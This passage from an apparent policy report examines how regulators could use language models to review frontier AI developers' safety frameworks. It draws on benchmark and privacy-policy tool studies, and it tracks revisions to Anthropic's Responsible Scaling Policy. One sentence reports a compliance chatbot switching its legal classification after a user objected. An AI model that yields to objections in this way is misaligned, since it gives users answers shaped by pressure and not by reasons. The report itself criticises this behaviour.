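| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 46.7% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 53.3% | 42.5% | 4.2% |
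| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | 41.7% | 22.5% | 35.8% |
| o3 | 0.723 | 38.3% | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | 40.0% | 39.2% | 20.8% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 44.2% | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the median expert on all but seven excerpts. The experts' agreement with one another was an alpha of 0.651, which Marino and colleagues call moderate and too low for strong conclusions. The 0.863 figure compares a model with the experts' median, which smooths out individual differences, while the 0.651 figure compares individual experts with each other, so the higher number doesn't show that the model did better than the lawyers.

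In a fairer test on 60 excerpts, a model passed against a lawyer if its scores were at least as close to the other two lawyers' scores as that lawyer's were. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed against all three lawyers, GPT-5 and Grok 4 each passed against two, and the other seven models passed against none.

Much of the lawyers' disagreement came from two people, one habitually strict and one habitually lenient. Excluding their scores raises alpha to 0.786, though the researchers kept them in the analysis. A regulator could expect similar habits among its own staff, and could identify them with little effort by having everyone score the same few documents first.

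Leniency is the more dangerous error for a regulator because it means missed problems. When Marino and colleagues told GPT-4o that its scores should be "harsh but fair", the average amount by which it scored above the experts fell from 0.458 points to 0.125. But kappa also fell, from 0.775 to 0.722, and its average error grew from 0.558 points to 0.642. The harsher prompt lowered the scores overall but made GPT-4o worse at telling good excerpts from bad ones. Removing the text of the law reduced kappa more than the harsher prompt did, to 0.654, which is why the procedure puts the legal text beside every question.

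The results apply only loosely to frontier developers' documents. A model wrote the excerpts, although the lawyers found most of them plausible. The excerpts concern high-risk systems such as hiring tools, which are subject to different requirements from general-purpose models. Each excerpt also covers only one article, so the task never required searching a long document.

The most important limit of AIReg-Bench for this purpose is that its instructions for generating violations ruled out missing details in the documentation. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can recognise a bad practice that the documentation describes, and a high score is no evidence that the model can notice a missing element. Marino and colleagues also warn that developers could tailor their documentation to get a favourable result from a model. In a checklist review, a company could do this by writing one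 bland sentence for each element.

All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a run on 2026 models. In the closest newer test, Virgolin and colleagues used 110 expert-written questions about the Act to compare five purpose-built assistants with three off-the-shelf systems, two of them based on GPT-5.5. Only two of the five assistants consistently did better than the off-the-shelf systems. The sample is small and self-selected, since the organisers approached about 50 developers. Even so, a regulator offered a specialist tool should compare it with a general model on the regulator's own documents before paying for it.

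### Ready-made compliance checkers

Several free tools are advertised as checking compliance with the EU AI Act. They are mostly for companies assessing themselves, but a regulator might consider using one, and companies may cite their results. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve, of which eight are questionnaires, two are chatbots, and two analyse technical material such as test results or documentation. The study ran six invented scenarios, from a spam filter to a provider of a general-purpose model, through the eight questionnaires and analysed the 48 resulting reports.

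The tools were better at sorting systems into legal categories than at checking what the categories require. Ten of the twelve covered prohibited practices and the definition of high-risk systems. Only four or five covered each of the duties on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight and security. For general-purpose models, nine covered the test for systemic risk and six covered the duties that follow from it. Tao and colleagues explain that a few questions can be enough to determine a system's category, but checking the duties requires evidence about how a company works.

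One academic tool, AI Compliance Verifier, comes close to what a regulator needs. It derives checklists from the text of the Act and compares them with a model's documentation to find missing items. But it does not cover the general duties of general-purpose model providers, so it would need a new checklist to be useful for reviewing a Model Report.

The reports were also vague. On average, 65% of their sentences contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely", compared with 13% to 23% in the collections of text that researchers use to study hedging. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that those collections allow only a rough comparison. Some legal uncertainty is also real. They sensibly suggest that a report should give an answer based on the known facts, name the missing fact, and explain how it could change the answer. The "unknown" row in the table of answers follows this advice.

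Most of this is weak evidence about language models, because only the two chatbots use AI. Given the same prompt, one of them wrongly classed a system as prohibited when it ran on GPT-4o and correctly classed it as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, a checker changed its answer from "prohibited" to "high-risk" after the user objected. The second answer was right, but an objection is not a legal reason, and changing answers when users object could also turn a right answer into a wrong one.

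A regulator should record which model and version produced each answer, and rerun a fixed set of test documents whenever the supplier changes the model. If a company disputes a finding and points to page 83, the reviewer should put page 83 and the original question into a new request, without the company's objection, rather than dispute the earlier answer with the model.

Tao and colleagues conclude that the tools are useful for early orientation but may give users "a false sense of compliance". Their annotators settled disagreements by discussion and did not calculate an agreement rate, so small differences between tools deserve less weight than the overall pattern.

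### A violation that could not have happened

Automated review can also report violations of a law that did not apply. *OmniCompliance-100K* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) contains 106,009 cases for testing and improving the safety of language models, each matched to one of 12,985 rules from 74 laws and policies. Grok 4.1, using web search, found and labelled the cases. The dataset includes 1,501 cases for SB 53, which would provide many precedents if they were genuine.

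One entry that Hu and colleagues print as an example concerns Mixtral 8x7B, a model that the French company Mistral AI released in late 2023. The entry describes the model card as containing little about safety testing and marks it "VIOLATES". But SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the same appendix, so a 2023 model card could not have violated it. The entry also gives no training compute, so it does not show that Mixtral was a frontier model under the Act. The "rule" it cites is the Legislature's opening finding that voluntary reporting had been uneven, and that finding explains why the law exists but imposes no obligations.

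The method makes such errors likely. Hu and colleagues split each law into its smallest parts and treated every part as a rule. This produced 166 rules for SB 53, including its legislative findings. For each rule, the prompt asked for eight to ten real-world examples and allowed "closely analogous" ones if no exact match existed. Few real cases can have existed for a law this new. The prompt offered only two labels, "VIOLATES" and "COMPLIES", with no way to record that the rule did not apply.

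The human check did not catch the error because it tested only relevance, not whether the label was correct. Three doctoral students in computational linguistics scored whether each sampled case was relevant to its rule, and the SB 53 sample scored 92%. The Mixtral card is relevant to a finding about uneven reporting.

These labels then became the answer key for testing other models, so a model that correctly said Mistral had broken no rule would be marked wrong. We can't tell from one bad entry how many of the other 106,008 are wrong, and the search had more material for older laws with years of published rulings. But nobody should cite an SB 53 entry as a precedent, or use it to test a reviewer, without checking it first.

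### Comparing developers whose levels have different names

A reviewer who has answered the same questions for several companies can put the answers in a table with elements as rows and companies as columns. A cell containing only "yes" doesn't show whether the company's paragraph is precise or vague. Stelling and colleagues offer a good model for more detailed cells. Each of their 780 cells contains a score, quotations, reasoning and a suggestion for how the company could improve, which a regulator could adapt into a question for the company.

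Risk levels are the hardest row to fill because companies define the same terms differently and use different terms for the same thing. Matching levels by name or rank would therefore give false matches. It is safer to have the language model break each definition into the same fields, with a quotation for each: the kind of harm, who gets the help, what they could do with it, the baseline for comparison, the test, and what the company does when a model reaches the level. The reviewer then compares the fields. For the biological and chemical thresholds described earlier, two of these fields are enough to show the problem with matching by name or rank.

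| Company's own level | Who the model helps | With what |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Novices | Creating a known threat |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Creating a novel threat |
| Microsoft, medium risk | Experts | Creating a known threat |
| G42, biological threshold | People with introductory biology experience | Developing a weapon |

Microsoft's medium level has no counterpart at OpenAI, so the OpenAI cell should contain "no equivalent level". "Missing" would wrongly suggest that OpenAI left out something the law requires. G42's threshold and OpenAI's "High" look similar, but someone with introductory biology experience may know more than a novice, so the entry should be "overlaps". A language model can fill in the fields and propose matches, but a subject expert should decide whether two levels are equivalent, because equivalence depends on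 how much the extra training helps.

Risk categories can also change name and move between documents. Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* compares the documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta from 2023 to 2026. OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, had a graded scale for persuasion, the risk that a model could be used to change people's beliefs. The company dropped the category in April 2025 and left the subject to its usage policies and misuse investigations. Its separate Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026 in response to the Californian and European laws, covers "harmful manipulation", a somewhat narrower version of the same risk.

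A reviewer who put only the 2025 framework in OpenAI's column would record no coverage of manipulation, and might do the same with the new document included if they searched it for "persuasion". Each column should therefore list every document the company treats as part of its framework, with dates, and the search should describe the risk instead of using one company's term for it.

The definition of "severe" needs its own row because two companies may have set their thresholds for disasters of very different sizes. OpenAI's 2025 revision limited the framework to harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is far above the bar in SB 53. The legal check on OpenAI should use the definition in the 2026 document, which the company wrote to meet the law.

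## What automated analysis of privacy policies found

Privacy regulators had a similar problem before AI regulators did. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and several American laws require companies to tell people what personal data they collect, usually in a privacy policy, and no agency can read all the policies. Researchers have spent about a decade building software to check them, and the software's error rates are a useful guide for anyone who wants to check safety frameworks the same way.

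### From hand-labelled policies to language models

The early tools learned from policies that people had labelled by hand. *The Creation and Analysis of a Website Privacy Policy Corpus* (Wilson, Schaub and colleagues, 2016) introduced a widely used collection called OPP-115. According to the Usable Privacy Policy Project's *Human-Annotated Privacy Policies*, law students annotated the collection's 115 website policies under ten categories of data practice. *Privacy at Scale* (2020) reports about 23,000 annotations.

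*Polisis* (2018) describes a larger system, in which a language model learned the vocabulary of privacy policies from 130,000 examples. Classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) then labelled the practices in each policy. The system assigned privacy icons, symbols that summarise a policy, with 88.4% accuracy. That figure combines misses and false alarms, which a regulator would need to know separately.

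Other tools check whether a policy contains what the GDPR requires. AutoCompliance sorts sentences by the requirements of Article 13, which covers data a company collects directly from people. PolicyChecker also covers Article 14, on data obtained from other sources, and uses rules based on the grammatical roles of words. It distinguishes disclosures that every policy must contain from those required only in some cases, such as who receives the data if the company shares it.

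*A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (Aryal, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared these tools with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same tasks, using the policies of ten popular apps, including ChatGPT, TikTok and WhatsApp. A short prompt described only the task, while a detailed prompt added definitions and rules. The scores below are F1, the measure *AbsenceBench* used, which falls with both misses and false alarms.

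| Task | Older tool | GPT-5.2, short prompt | GPT-5.2, detailed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, short prompt | Gemini 2.5 Pro, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 completeness | 48% (AutoCompliance) | 94% | 92% | 85% | 90% |
| Articles 13 and 14, with conditions | 68.7% (PolicyChecker) | 60.4% | 89.4% | 79.1% | 89.9% |
| Counting data types, recipients and purposes | 67.1% (PoliGraph) | 86.7% | 88.2% | 86.3% | 81.0% |

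GPT-5.2 needed no definitions in the prompt for the simpler GDPR task, but it did worse than the older tool on the more complicated one until the prompt included them. Training data probably contains much less commentary on SB 53 than on the GDPR, which is another reason to include the legal text with each question.

These tests are small, and the researchers wrote the answer keys for all three tasks themselves. The ten policies total 52,601 words, less than a single 150-page system card at 500 words a page. The average policy is about as long as one of the ten-page passages in the checklist procedure, so the results support asking about a card passage by passage. They are no evidence that a model can find an omission when given the whole card at once.

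Aryal and colleagues also had the models label ten OPP-115 policies. Gemini's best overall F1 was 79.4%. They compare this with the human annotators' kappa of 0.76 to argue that using Gemini is like adding another annotator. But kappa corrects for chance agreement and F1 doesn't, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. The models may also have seen the labels in training, since they have been public for years.

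Of 1,504 sentences that the models in the study quoted as evidence, between 92.2% and 98.2%, depending on the model and prompt, matched the policy exactly or nearly so. The rest were shortened or merged sentences, and the researchers found no invented ones among those they examined. A quotation check that accepts only exact matches would therefore reject some genuine evidence, so a person should review a failed match before anyone calls it a hallucination.

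### Contradictions within one policy

A policy can contain every required element and still contradict itself. *PolicyLint* (Andow, Mahmud and colleagues, 2019) detects such contradictions automatically. It first reduces each sentence about data to who acts, what they do, what data they do it to, and who receives the data. It then uses phrases such as "personal information, such as your email address", found across thousands of policies, to identify an email address as a kind of personal information. Finally, it looks for pairs of statements that can't both be true.

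Andow and colleagues used PolicyLint to check 11,430 app policies and found logical contradictions in 14.2% of them. One recipe app's policy, for example, stated that the developer did not collect personally identifiable information, and later that it might collect users' email addresses. The developer apparently didn't count an email address as personal information, but PolicyLint treats this as a logical contradiction because the policy denies a broad practice and then admits a specific case of it. A policy that admits a broad practice and then denies a specific case is usually just stating an exception. The researchers reviewed 510 contradictions by hand and concluded that many pointed to misleading or otherwise problematic policies.

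The tool no longer works well. On the ten policies from 2026, it flagged five contradictions, all in one company's policy and all false. The language models found some real contradictions, but most of what they flagged was also wrong. With the detailed prompt, 5 of GPT-5.2's 19 findings were real, compared with 4 of 44 with the short prompt. One false alarm concerned WhatsApp, whose policy names an Irish company as the service provider for European users and an American one as the contact for privacy questions. This isn't a contradiction, because a company can have subsidiaries.

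Across both models and both prompts, Aryal and colleagues counted 18 different real contradictions, 15 of which were caught by only one combination of model and prompt. Running several models therefore finds more problems, but it also produces more false alarms. Checking every flagged pair by hand would be unworkable for a million apps, but a person could do it for a dozen safety frameworks in a few days at most.

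### Comparing policies with what apps do

The strongest findings came from comparing policies with the apps' behaviour. *MAPS* (Zimmeck, Story and colleagues, 2019) did this for 1,035,853 free Android apps. A lawyer annotated 350 app policies to train and test the text classifiers. Other software searched each app's code for instructions that retrieve data such as the phone's location, and worked out whether the developer or another company had written them. If an app accessed some data and its policy didn't disclose this, even in general terms, MAPS recorded a "potential compliance issue".

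About 12.1% of apps had at least one such issue involving location. Only 15.3% used location, so roughly four in five of those failed to disclose some of that use. Almost half of all apps had no link to a privacy policy. Of the apps with a link, 31% had no policy that the software could analyse, because the page was missing, unrelated or not in English.

These figures are more reliable for the app store as a whole than for any one app. On a test set of 100 apps, the average F1 for potential issues was 71%, and precision, the share of flagged issues that were real, ranged from 29% to 100% depending on the practice.

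The policy classifiers also show why the score for detecting an omission depends on how common omissions are. In the test set, 99 of 100 policies did not mention other companies collecting one type of SIM card number. When MAPS reported this omission, it was right 99% of the time, but a program that always reported an omission would have done equally well. The developer's own collection of email addresses was a harder test, because only 20 policies failed to mention it. The published rates imply that MAPS identified 18 of those 20 but also reported omissions in about five policies that did mention it, so about one in five of the omissions it reported was false. Safety frameworks written to meet SB 53 should resemble the email case, with most elements present, so the share of reported omissions that are false will probably be larger than a headline accuracy figure suggests.

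In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Andow, Mahmud and colleagues (2020) ran apps instead of reading their code. Their tool, PoliCheck, used network traffic to identify what data left the phone and which company received it, then looked for matching statements in the app's privacy policy. It sorted 45,603 data flows from 13,796 apps into five types.

| Type of disclosure | What the policy contains | Share of data flows |
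|---|---|---|
| Clear | The exact data and the exact recipient | 0.5% |
| Vague | Only broad terms for the data, the recipient or both | 56.1% |
| Omitted | Nothing that covers the flow | 31.6% |
| Incorrect | A statement that the flow does not happen | 4.2% |
| Ambiguous | Statements that contradict each other | 7.6% |

(The shares come from the counts in the paper's text, which add up to the total. Its summary table has slightly different counts that don't.)

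In one incorrect disclosure, the privacy policy for the game Furby BOOM! stated that its apps did not send the device ID to the developer or any third party. But the game sent the phone's unique hardware number to Unity, which makes the software the game runs on.

Many policies disclose what "we" collect but don't mention that advertisers collect the same data through the same app. Andow and colleagues estimate that a tool that didn't distinguish between these recipients would wrongly pass up to 38.4% of the apps.

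The PoliCheck paper also acknowledges that the tool is less precise on omitted disclosures than on the other types. One likely reason is that the software extracted no usable statements from 775 policies, so PoliCheck counts any data flow from those apps as omitted, whatever the policy contains. The checklist procedure guards against this by comparing the extracted text with the original pages.

Some checks need much less analysis of the text. *On The Ridiculousness of Notice and Consent* (2019) reports that 9,424 apps sent personal identifiers without the standard encryption for internet traffic. Of these, 28.4% (nearly 2,700) claimed to take measures to secure data transfers, a claim that a single technical test called into question.

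### Policies before and after the GDPR

Privacy policies were already covering more practices before the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018. In MAPS, which finished collecting its data ten days earlier, Zimmeck and colleagues found that recently updated apps were more likely to have a policy and that their policies described more practices. But these apps also did more with people's data, and newer apps had more potential issues each, even though the share of practices that went undisclosed was falling.

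PoliCheck's sample dates from 2019, after the GDPR took effect. The law requires companies to disclose who receives personal data, or at least the categories of recipient, but developers disclosed 40.4% of the data flows to other companies only with the term "third party". This is weak evidence about the law's effect, because the two studies used different apps and methods, and many of the apps may not have had European users. The privacy policies of the ten apps in the 2026 test averaged about 5,300 words, but there is no matching sample from before the GDPR. A before-and-after comparison would have to follow the same companies' policies through the change in law, which is much easier for a few frontier developers than for an app store.

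### What regulators did with the tools

Zimmeck and colleagues tried MAPS with several regulatory agencies. The trial described in most detail was with staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the children's privacy law COPPA. They used MAPS to pick out nine popular apps whose developers had assured Google that they complied with COPPA. The software flagged 60 practices in the apps' code. The researchers checked these by hand, confirmed 47, rejected ten and could not settle three. They found no practices that the software had missed. Legal experts also confirmed the software's analysis of the policies. One app's policy was a single line saying that the app collected no personal information, but other companies' code in the app accessed cookies and device identifiers.

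MAPS detects that an app accesses data, which doesn't prove a COPPA violation. A COPPA case needs evidence that the data left the phone, and getting it requires someone to run the app and watch its traffic. Zimmeck and colleagues present the pilot as a way to choose which apps to investigate, and they report no resulting enforcement action.

The FTC has brought cases over omitted and incorrect disclosures. The social network Path listed "certain information" its app collected, such as the IP address and browser type, and the FTC did not accept that this list covered users' contacts. In 2019, however, Andow and colleagues knew of no precedent for a regulator acting on a policy that contradicted itself. When they contacted companies with contradictory policies, several corrected them. An AI regulator could use a similar approach, since a letter asking which of two statements is correct takes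 little work and doesn't accuse anyone of a breach.

### What carries over to safety frameworks

The most useful lesson is to record who does what. A framework might state that "our models undergo rigorous evaluation", and a careless reviewer could count that as outside assessment, much as earlier tools treated statements about the developer's own data collection as covering collection by advertisers. PolicyLint's four parts can be adapted to safety commitments as the party responsible, the action, the model it applies to and the condition that triggers it. PoliCheck's types are better than a "yes" or "no" for comparing a commitment with evidence, because they distinguish a vague promise from a broken one.

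Vague text also makes people disagree. Two law students double-checked 35 of the MAPS policies, and agreement between the annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) averaged 0.78 but fell to 0.49 for one practice. A regulator measuring agreement among its own reviewers should therefore measure it separately for each element, since an average could hide a question that even lawyers can't answer consistently.

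The tools' scale is less useful for reviewing frontier developers. MAPS described a million apps, so its overall results could tolerate many individual errors. In a review of six developers, a false finding about one affects a sixth of the sample and would probably lead to a dispute with its lawyers. There are also too few safety frameworks to train a classifier in the same way, since MAPS used 188 policies for training alone and METR's 2025 comparison covered only twelve companies. Current language models don't need that training, which is the main reason automated review of so few documents is practical. Cost isn't an obstacle either, as Aryal and colleagues spent about $350 on all their experiments.

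Anyone can download an app, run it and watch what data it sends, without the developer's cooperation. The main thing missing for frontier AI is an equivalent check. Outsiders can test a released model's answers, but they can't observe whether the company ran its dangerous-capability tests before release, how it protects the model's weights, or how its staff use unreleased models. Most of what a safety framework promises happens inside the company. Privacy researchers faced a similar limit, because PoliCheck could follow data only as far as a company's servers.

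## Tracking changes between versions of a safety framework

Outsiders can't watch a developer keep most of the promises in its safety framework, but they can see when the developer rewrites them. Some developers do this often. The changelog in the July 2026 edition of Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, lists five versions in under five months, from 3.0 on 24 February to 3.4 on 8 July. The earlier reading estimate assumed one revision a year, so it is too low for Anthropic.

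SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its published framework, so compliance depends on which version was in force. A reviewer who checks a system card from March against the framework's July version may report a breach that never happened or miss a real one.

### Saving every version

The reviewer saves each version with its date, address and hash, as in the checklist procedure. Software can do this every day and compare the hashes. It should also log the days when nothing changed, because they show the earliest date a change could have happened.

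Comparing hashes of a whole web page produces frequent false alarms, because the hash changes whenever the company edits a menu. For example, ConductAtlas (2026), a website that monitors companies' online policies, has a 4 September entry on OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. The entry includes two saved copies with times, hashes and version numbers, and lists one sentence as removed and three as modified. All the changes are outside the framework's text, in parts of the page such as a "Loading…" label and the list of suggested articles.

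The entry's summary is also wrong. It reports that the update removed a link to an article about the Hugging Face incident, but the comparison below it shows that link in the new copy, one place further down. The removed link was to an article about data retention. An August entry from ConductAtlas describes the framework as now leading with a piece on cyber defence, but that piece was only another suggested article.

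The larger problem is that ConductAtlas compared versions of a nine-sentence page that links to the framework, rather than versions of the framework itself. The September summary describes the framework as unchanged in substance, which may be true, but comparing those nine sentences can't show it. A regulator's software should therefore follow the link, save the framework, strip out menus and suggested articles, and alert someone only when the remaining text changes.

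The Midas Project, a watchdog group, runs Watchtower, which tracks changes to AI companies' policies. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* indexes published frameworks and names companies that promised a framework at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 but had not published one. It helps a reviewer decide which companies to monitor, but does not record changes to the frameworks. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* is an archived plain-text copy with a warning that it may omit footnotes and tables. Those omissions would matter because Anthropic has put several important changes in footnotes, and much of version 3.0 is a table.

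These trackers are useful as a second check, but a regulator that might have to prove what a company published on a given day needs its own copies.

### Why counting shared words fails

With two versions saved, the obvious next step is to compare their words. A common measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number of distinct words in either:

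J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

For example, the sentence "We will pause deployment until the required safeguards are in place" has 11 distinct words. If the company changes "will" to "may", the two versions share 10 of their 12 combined distinct words, for a score of 0.83. The score is high even though the company is no longer committing to pause deployment.

If the company instead writes "Our company halts every release while the protection it needs is missing", the promise is nearly the same, but the only word it shares with the original is "the", so the score is 1 ÷ 22, or 0.05. A reviewer who looked only at pairs scoring below 0.5 would read the harmless paraphrase and skip the broken promise. The problem is worse in longer passages, where a single changed verb affects the score even less.

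Comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers that retrieval software uses to represent meaning, should work better on the paraphrase. But the "will" and "may" sentences would probably still have almost identical embeddings, because they are about the same subject.

Word scores are better for judging whole documents. They can separate a light revision from a complete rewrite, and researchers have used similar scores to find companies whose annual reports changed unusually. After a light revision, a person can read a redline, a copy with the insertions and deletions marked. Anthropic's (2026) version page links to redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for version 3.0, which Anthropic describes as a comprehensive rewrite. A redline of a rewrite would mark almost every line.

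### Matching and labelling commitments

When a developer has rewritten its framework, a language model can work through the old version one commitment at a time. It quotes each commitment along with the passage in the new version that covers the same subject, and an ordinary program checks both quotations. If the model finds no match, it searches the new version again passage by passage, as the checklist procedure does for a "no". The reviewer then repeats the process from new to old to find additions. This is slower than asking the model "What did the company remove?", but Fu and colleagues found that models are poor at noticing missing text.

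The model then splits each matched pair into four fields. Three are adapted from PolicyLint: who acts, what they do to which models, and when they do it (now including any deadline). The fourth is how firmly the company commits to it.

To judge how firm a commitment is, the model has to read the whole verb phrase. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy contains the phrase "will strive to", which a search for "will" would count as a firm promise. A workable scale has four steps: "will", "will make a significant effort to", "aims to" and "may".

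The reviewer compares the fields and chooses a label. The examples below come from versions 2.2 and later of Anthropic's policy.

| Label | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Added | The old version has no counterpart | A report on the overall risk from Anthropic's models every three to six months (3.0) |
| Removed | The new version and the company's other documents have no counterpart | Notice to the US government when a model needs more than basic safeguards (in 2.2, absent from 3.0; Anthropic's other documents still need checking) |
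| Weakened | The commitment covers fewer cases, takes effect later or is less firm | Anthropic published policy changes "before" they took effect (2.2), then "prior to or on" the effective date (3.0) |
| Strengthened | The commitment covers more cases, takes effect sooner or is firmer | The trust that advises Anthropic's board can request outside review of risk reports (3.2) |
| Only reworded | All four fields are the same | Minor changes of terminology (3.3) |

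Whether a change is labelled a strengthening or a weakening depends on which versions the reviewer compares. Version 2.2 gave most staff only summaries of the company's main safety reports. Version 3.0 gave them the full, unredacted risk reports. Version 3.4 gave the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted copy to other staff, which is weaker than version 3.0 but stronger than version 2.2. A reviewer who compares only neighbouring versions would miss the improvement since version 2.2, and could also miss a commitment that a company loosened slightly five times in a row.

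Reviewers should classify changes themselves rather than rely on the company's labels. Anthropic's version page described the two main edits in version 3.1 as clarifications that did not significantly change the substance. The policy's own changelog gives a similar overall description, but describes the edit to one threshold as involving "some substantive changes". Neither description is dishonest, but a reviewer who read only the version page would have had less reason to examine that edit closely.

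### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The best-known change to any company's framework is the one Anthropic made in February 2026. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each stricter than the last. It presented itself as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Its most specific pledge covered any model in training that was at least as capable as one already needing ASL-3 security: "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

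Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* version 3.0 (2026) has no such clause. A search for "pause" turns up an argument that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on. The closest remaining commitments are in an appendix about competitors and use the word "delay".

| Field | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| What | Pause training | Delay development and deployment |
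| When it starts | A model in training is at least as capable as one that needs ASL-3 security, and that security is not in place | Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, clear evidence that no competitor soon will, and no strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk |
| When it ends | The security is in place and is sufficient for the model | Anthropic has that argument, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
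| How firmly | "Will", though a footnote allows weaker safeguards if a competitor goes ahead without equivalent ones | "Will" |

Anthropic also commits in the appendix that, if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

The correct label for this change is "weakened". Both versions use "will", so a search for softer verbs would have missed the change, which is in the conditions. "Highly capable" is a very high bar, since it means a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Even then, Anthropic promises to delay only when it is clearly ahead or when all its rivals are being careful.

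That label needs a note on the old clause's remaining effect. Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025, so the pledge to wait for ASL-3 security probably had little practical effect by 2026. Losing the general promise mattered more because it would have applied to the levels above ASL-3, which Version 2.2 had not yet defined.

Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons when it announced version 3.0. Tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the public case for action. Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. One company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards for higher levels alone. Anthropic considered defining those levels so they would be easy to meet, but decided this would undermine the policy's purpose. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining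 safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic of the result, summed it up more bluntly in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saying that Anthropic no longer commits to holding back a potentially unsafe model if someone else releases one first.

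*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary by Williams and Freund, compares the two policies in more detail. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. Under the new one, it starts from weaker safeguards and adopts stronger ones only if others do or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund worry that this makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. But they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

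Much of this dispute is about how strong the old pledge was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that it had specifically warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He concedes that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise. In the comments, one reader quotes an earlier description of such policies, which promised to delay development "if needed", and argues that it would be odd to read this as depending on what rivals did.

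The four fields help here because they record the footnote as part of the old pledge. With the footnote included, version 3.0 is still weaker than version 2.2, but by less than headlines about a broken promise suggested.

Anthropic has since made explicit, in version 3.1, that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, and added in version 3.4 that it "would strongly consider" doing so. A reviewer should label this "added" and put it near the bottom of the firmness scale. It doesn't restore the pledge, because a company can consider pausing, carry on, and still have done what it said it would.

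### Changed definitions and moved commitments

A company can also change what a commitment means without editing the sentence that contains it. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the ASL-3 security standard has to protect model weights against several kinds of attacker, including "internal employees". A footnote narrows this to insiders who have no access, even temporary, to the systems that process the weights. The previous version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

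Anthropic argued that the risks at that level came mostly from large numbers of users reaching an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal one added little risk. It described the edit on its version page as a minor revision to a footnote. The main security clause kept its wording but now covers fewer people, so a comparison that skipped footnotes would miss the change.

To catch commitments whose meaning changes while their wording stays the same, the reviewer keeps a list of defined terms for each version. When a definition changes, the language model finds every commitment that uses the term, and the reviewer labels those commitments again. "Highly capable" is a good term to track because Anthropic's promises to delay depend on it. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework linked the term to the threshold for automated AI research. Version 3.4 revised that threshold so that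 a model doesn't cross it while overall AI progress is constant or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. If the term still follows the threshold, the promises to delay may now apply in fewer cases, although their wording is the same as in February.

A commitment can also stay in the document but stop applying to the company. Version 2.2 required any model that could dramatically speed up AI development to be secured, at minimum, against theft by state-level attackers. Williams and Freund point out that this standard now appears only among version 3.0's recommendations for the whole industry. A search for the old name, "ASL-4 Security Standard", would suggest that Anthropic had deleted the requirement, and a search by subject would suggest that it had kept it. Comparing the "who" field shows that the responsible party changed from Anthropic to any "frontier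 developer". The verb also changed to "should".

Other commitments move to a different document. Version 3.0 puts many of Anthropic's plans into a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments". It also leaves duties under laws such as SB 53 to separate compliance documents. A reviewer should therefore search everything the company has published before labelling a commitment "removed". If the commitment has moved, the reviewer should record where it went and whether it became less firm.

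### What the law requires when a framework changes

Under SB 53's 30-day rule, a large developer that makes a material modification to its framework on 1 October has until 31 October to publish the new text and a justification.

The law doesn't define "material". A cautious reviewer could send a lawyer every change labelled "removed" or "weakened" that affects one of the law's ten subjects, along with every changed threshold or definition. Strengthening a commitment can also be a material change, and the duty to justify changes covers it too. Spelling and layout corrections can stay in the log.

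The reviewer also has to know which document the law applies to. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic says it meets the legal requirements through public documents "including" its Frontier Compliance Framework. If the Responsible Scaling Policy is not part of the legal framework, rewriting it did not trigger the 30-day rule. If it is, Anthropic met the deadline, because it published its reasons on the day the new version took effect. A regulator can settle the question by asking each company to list the documents that make up its framework.

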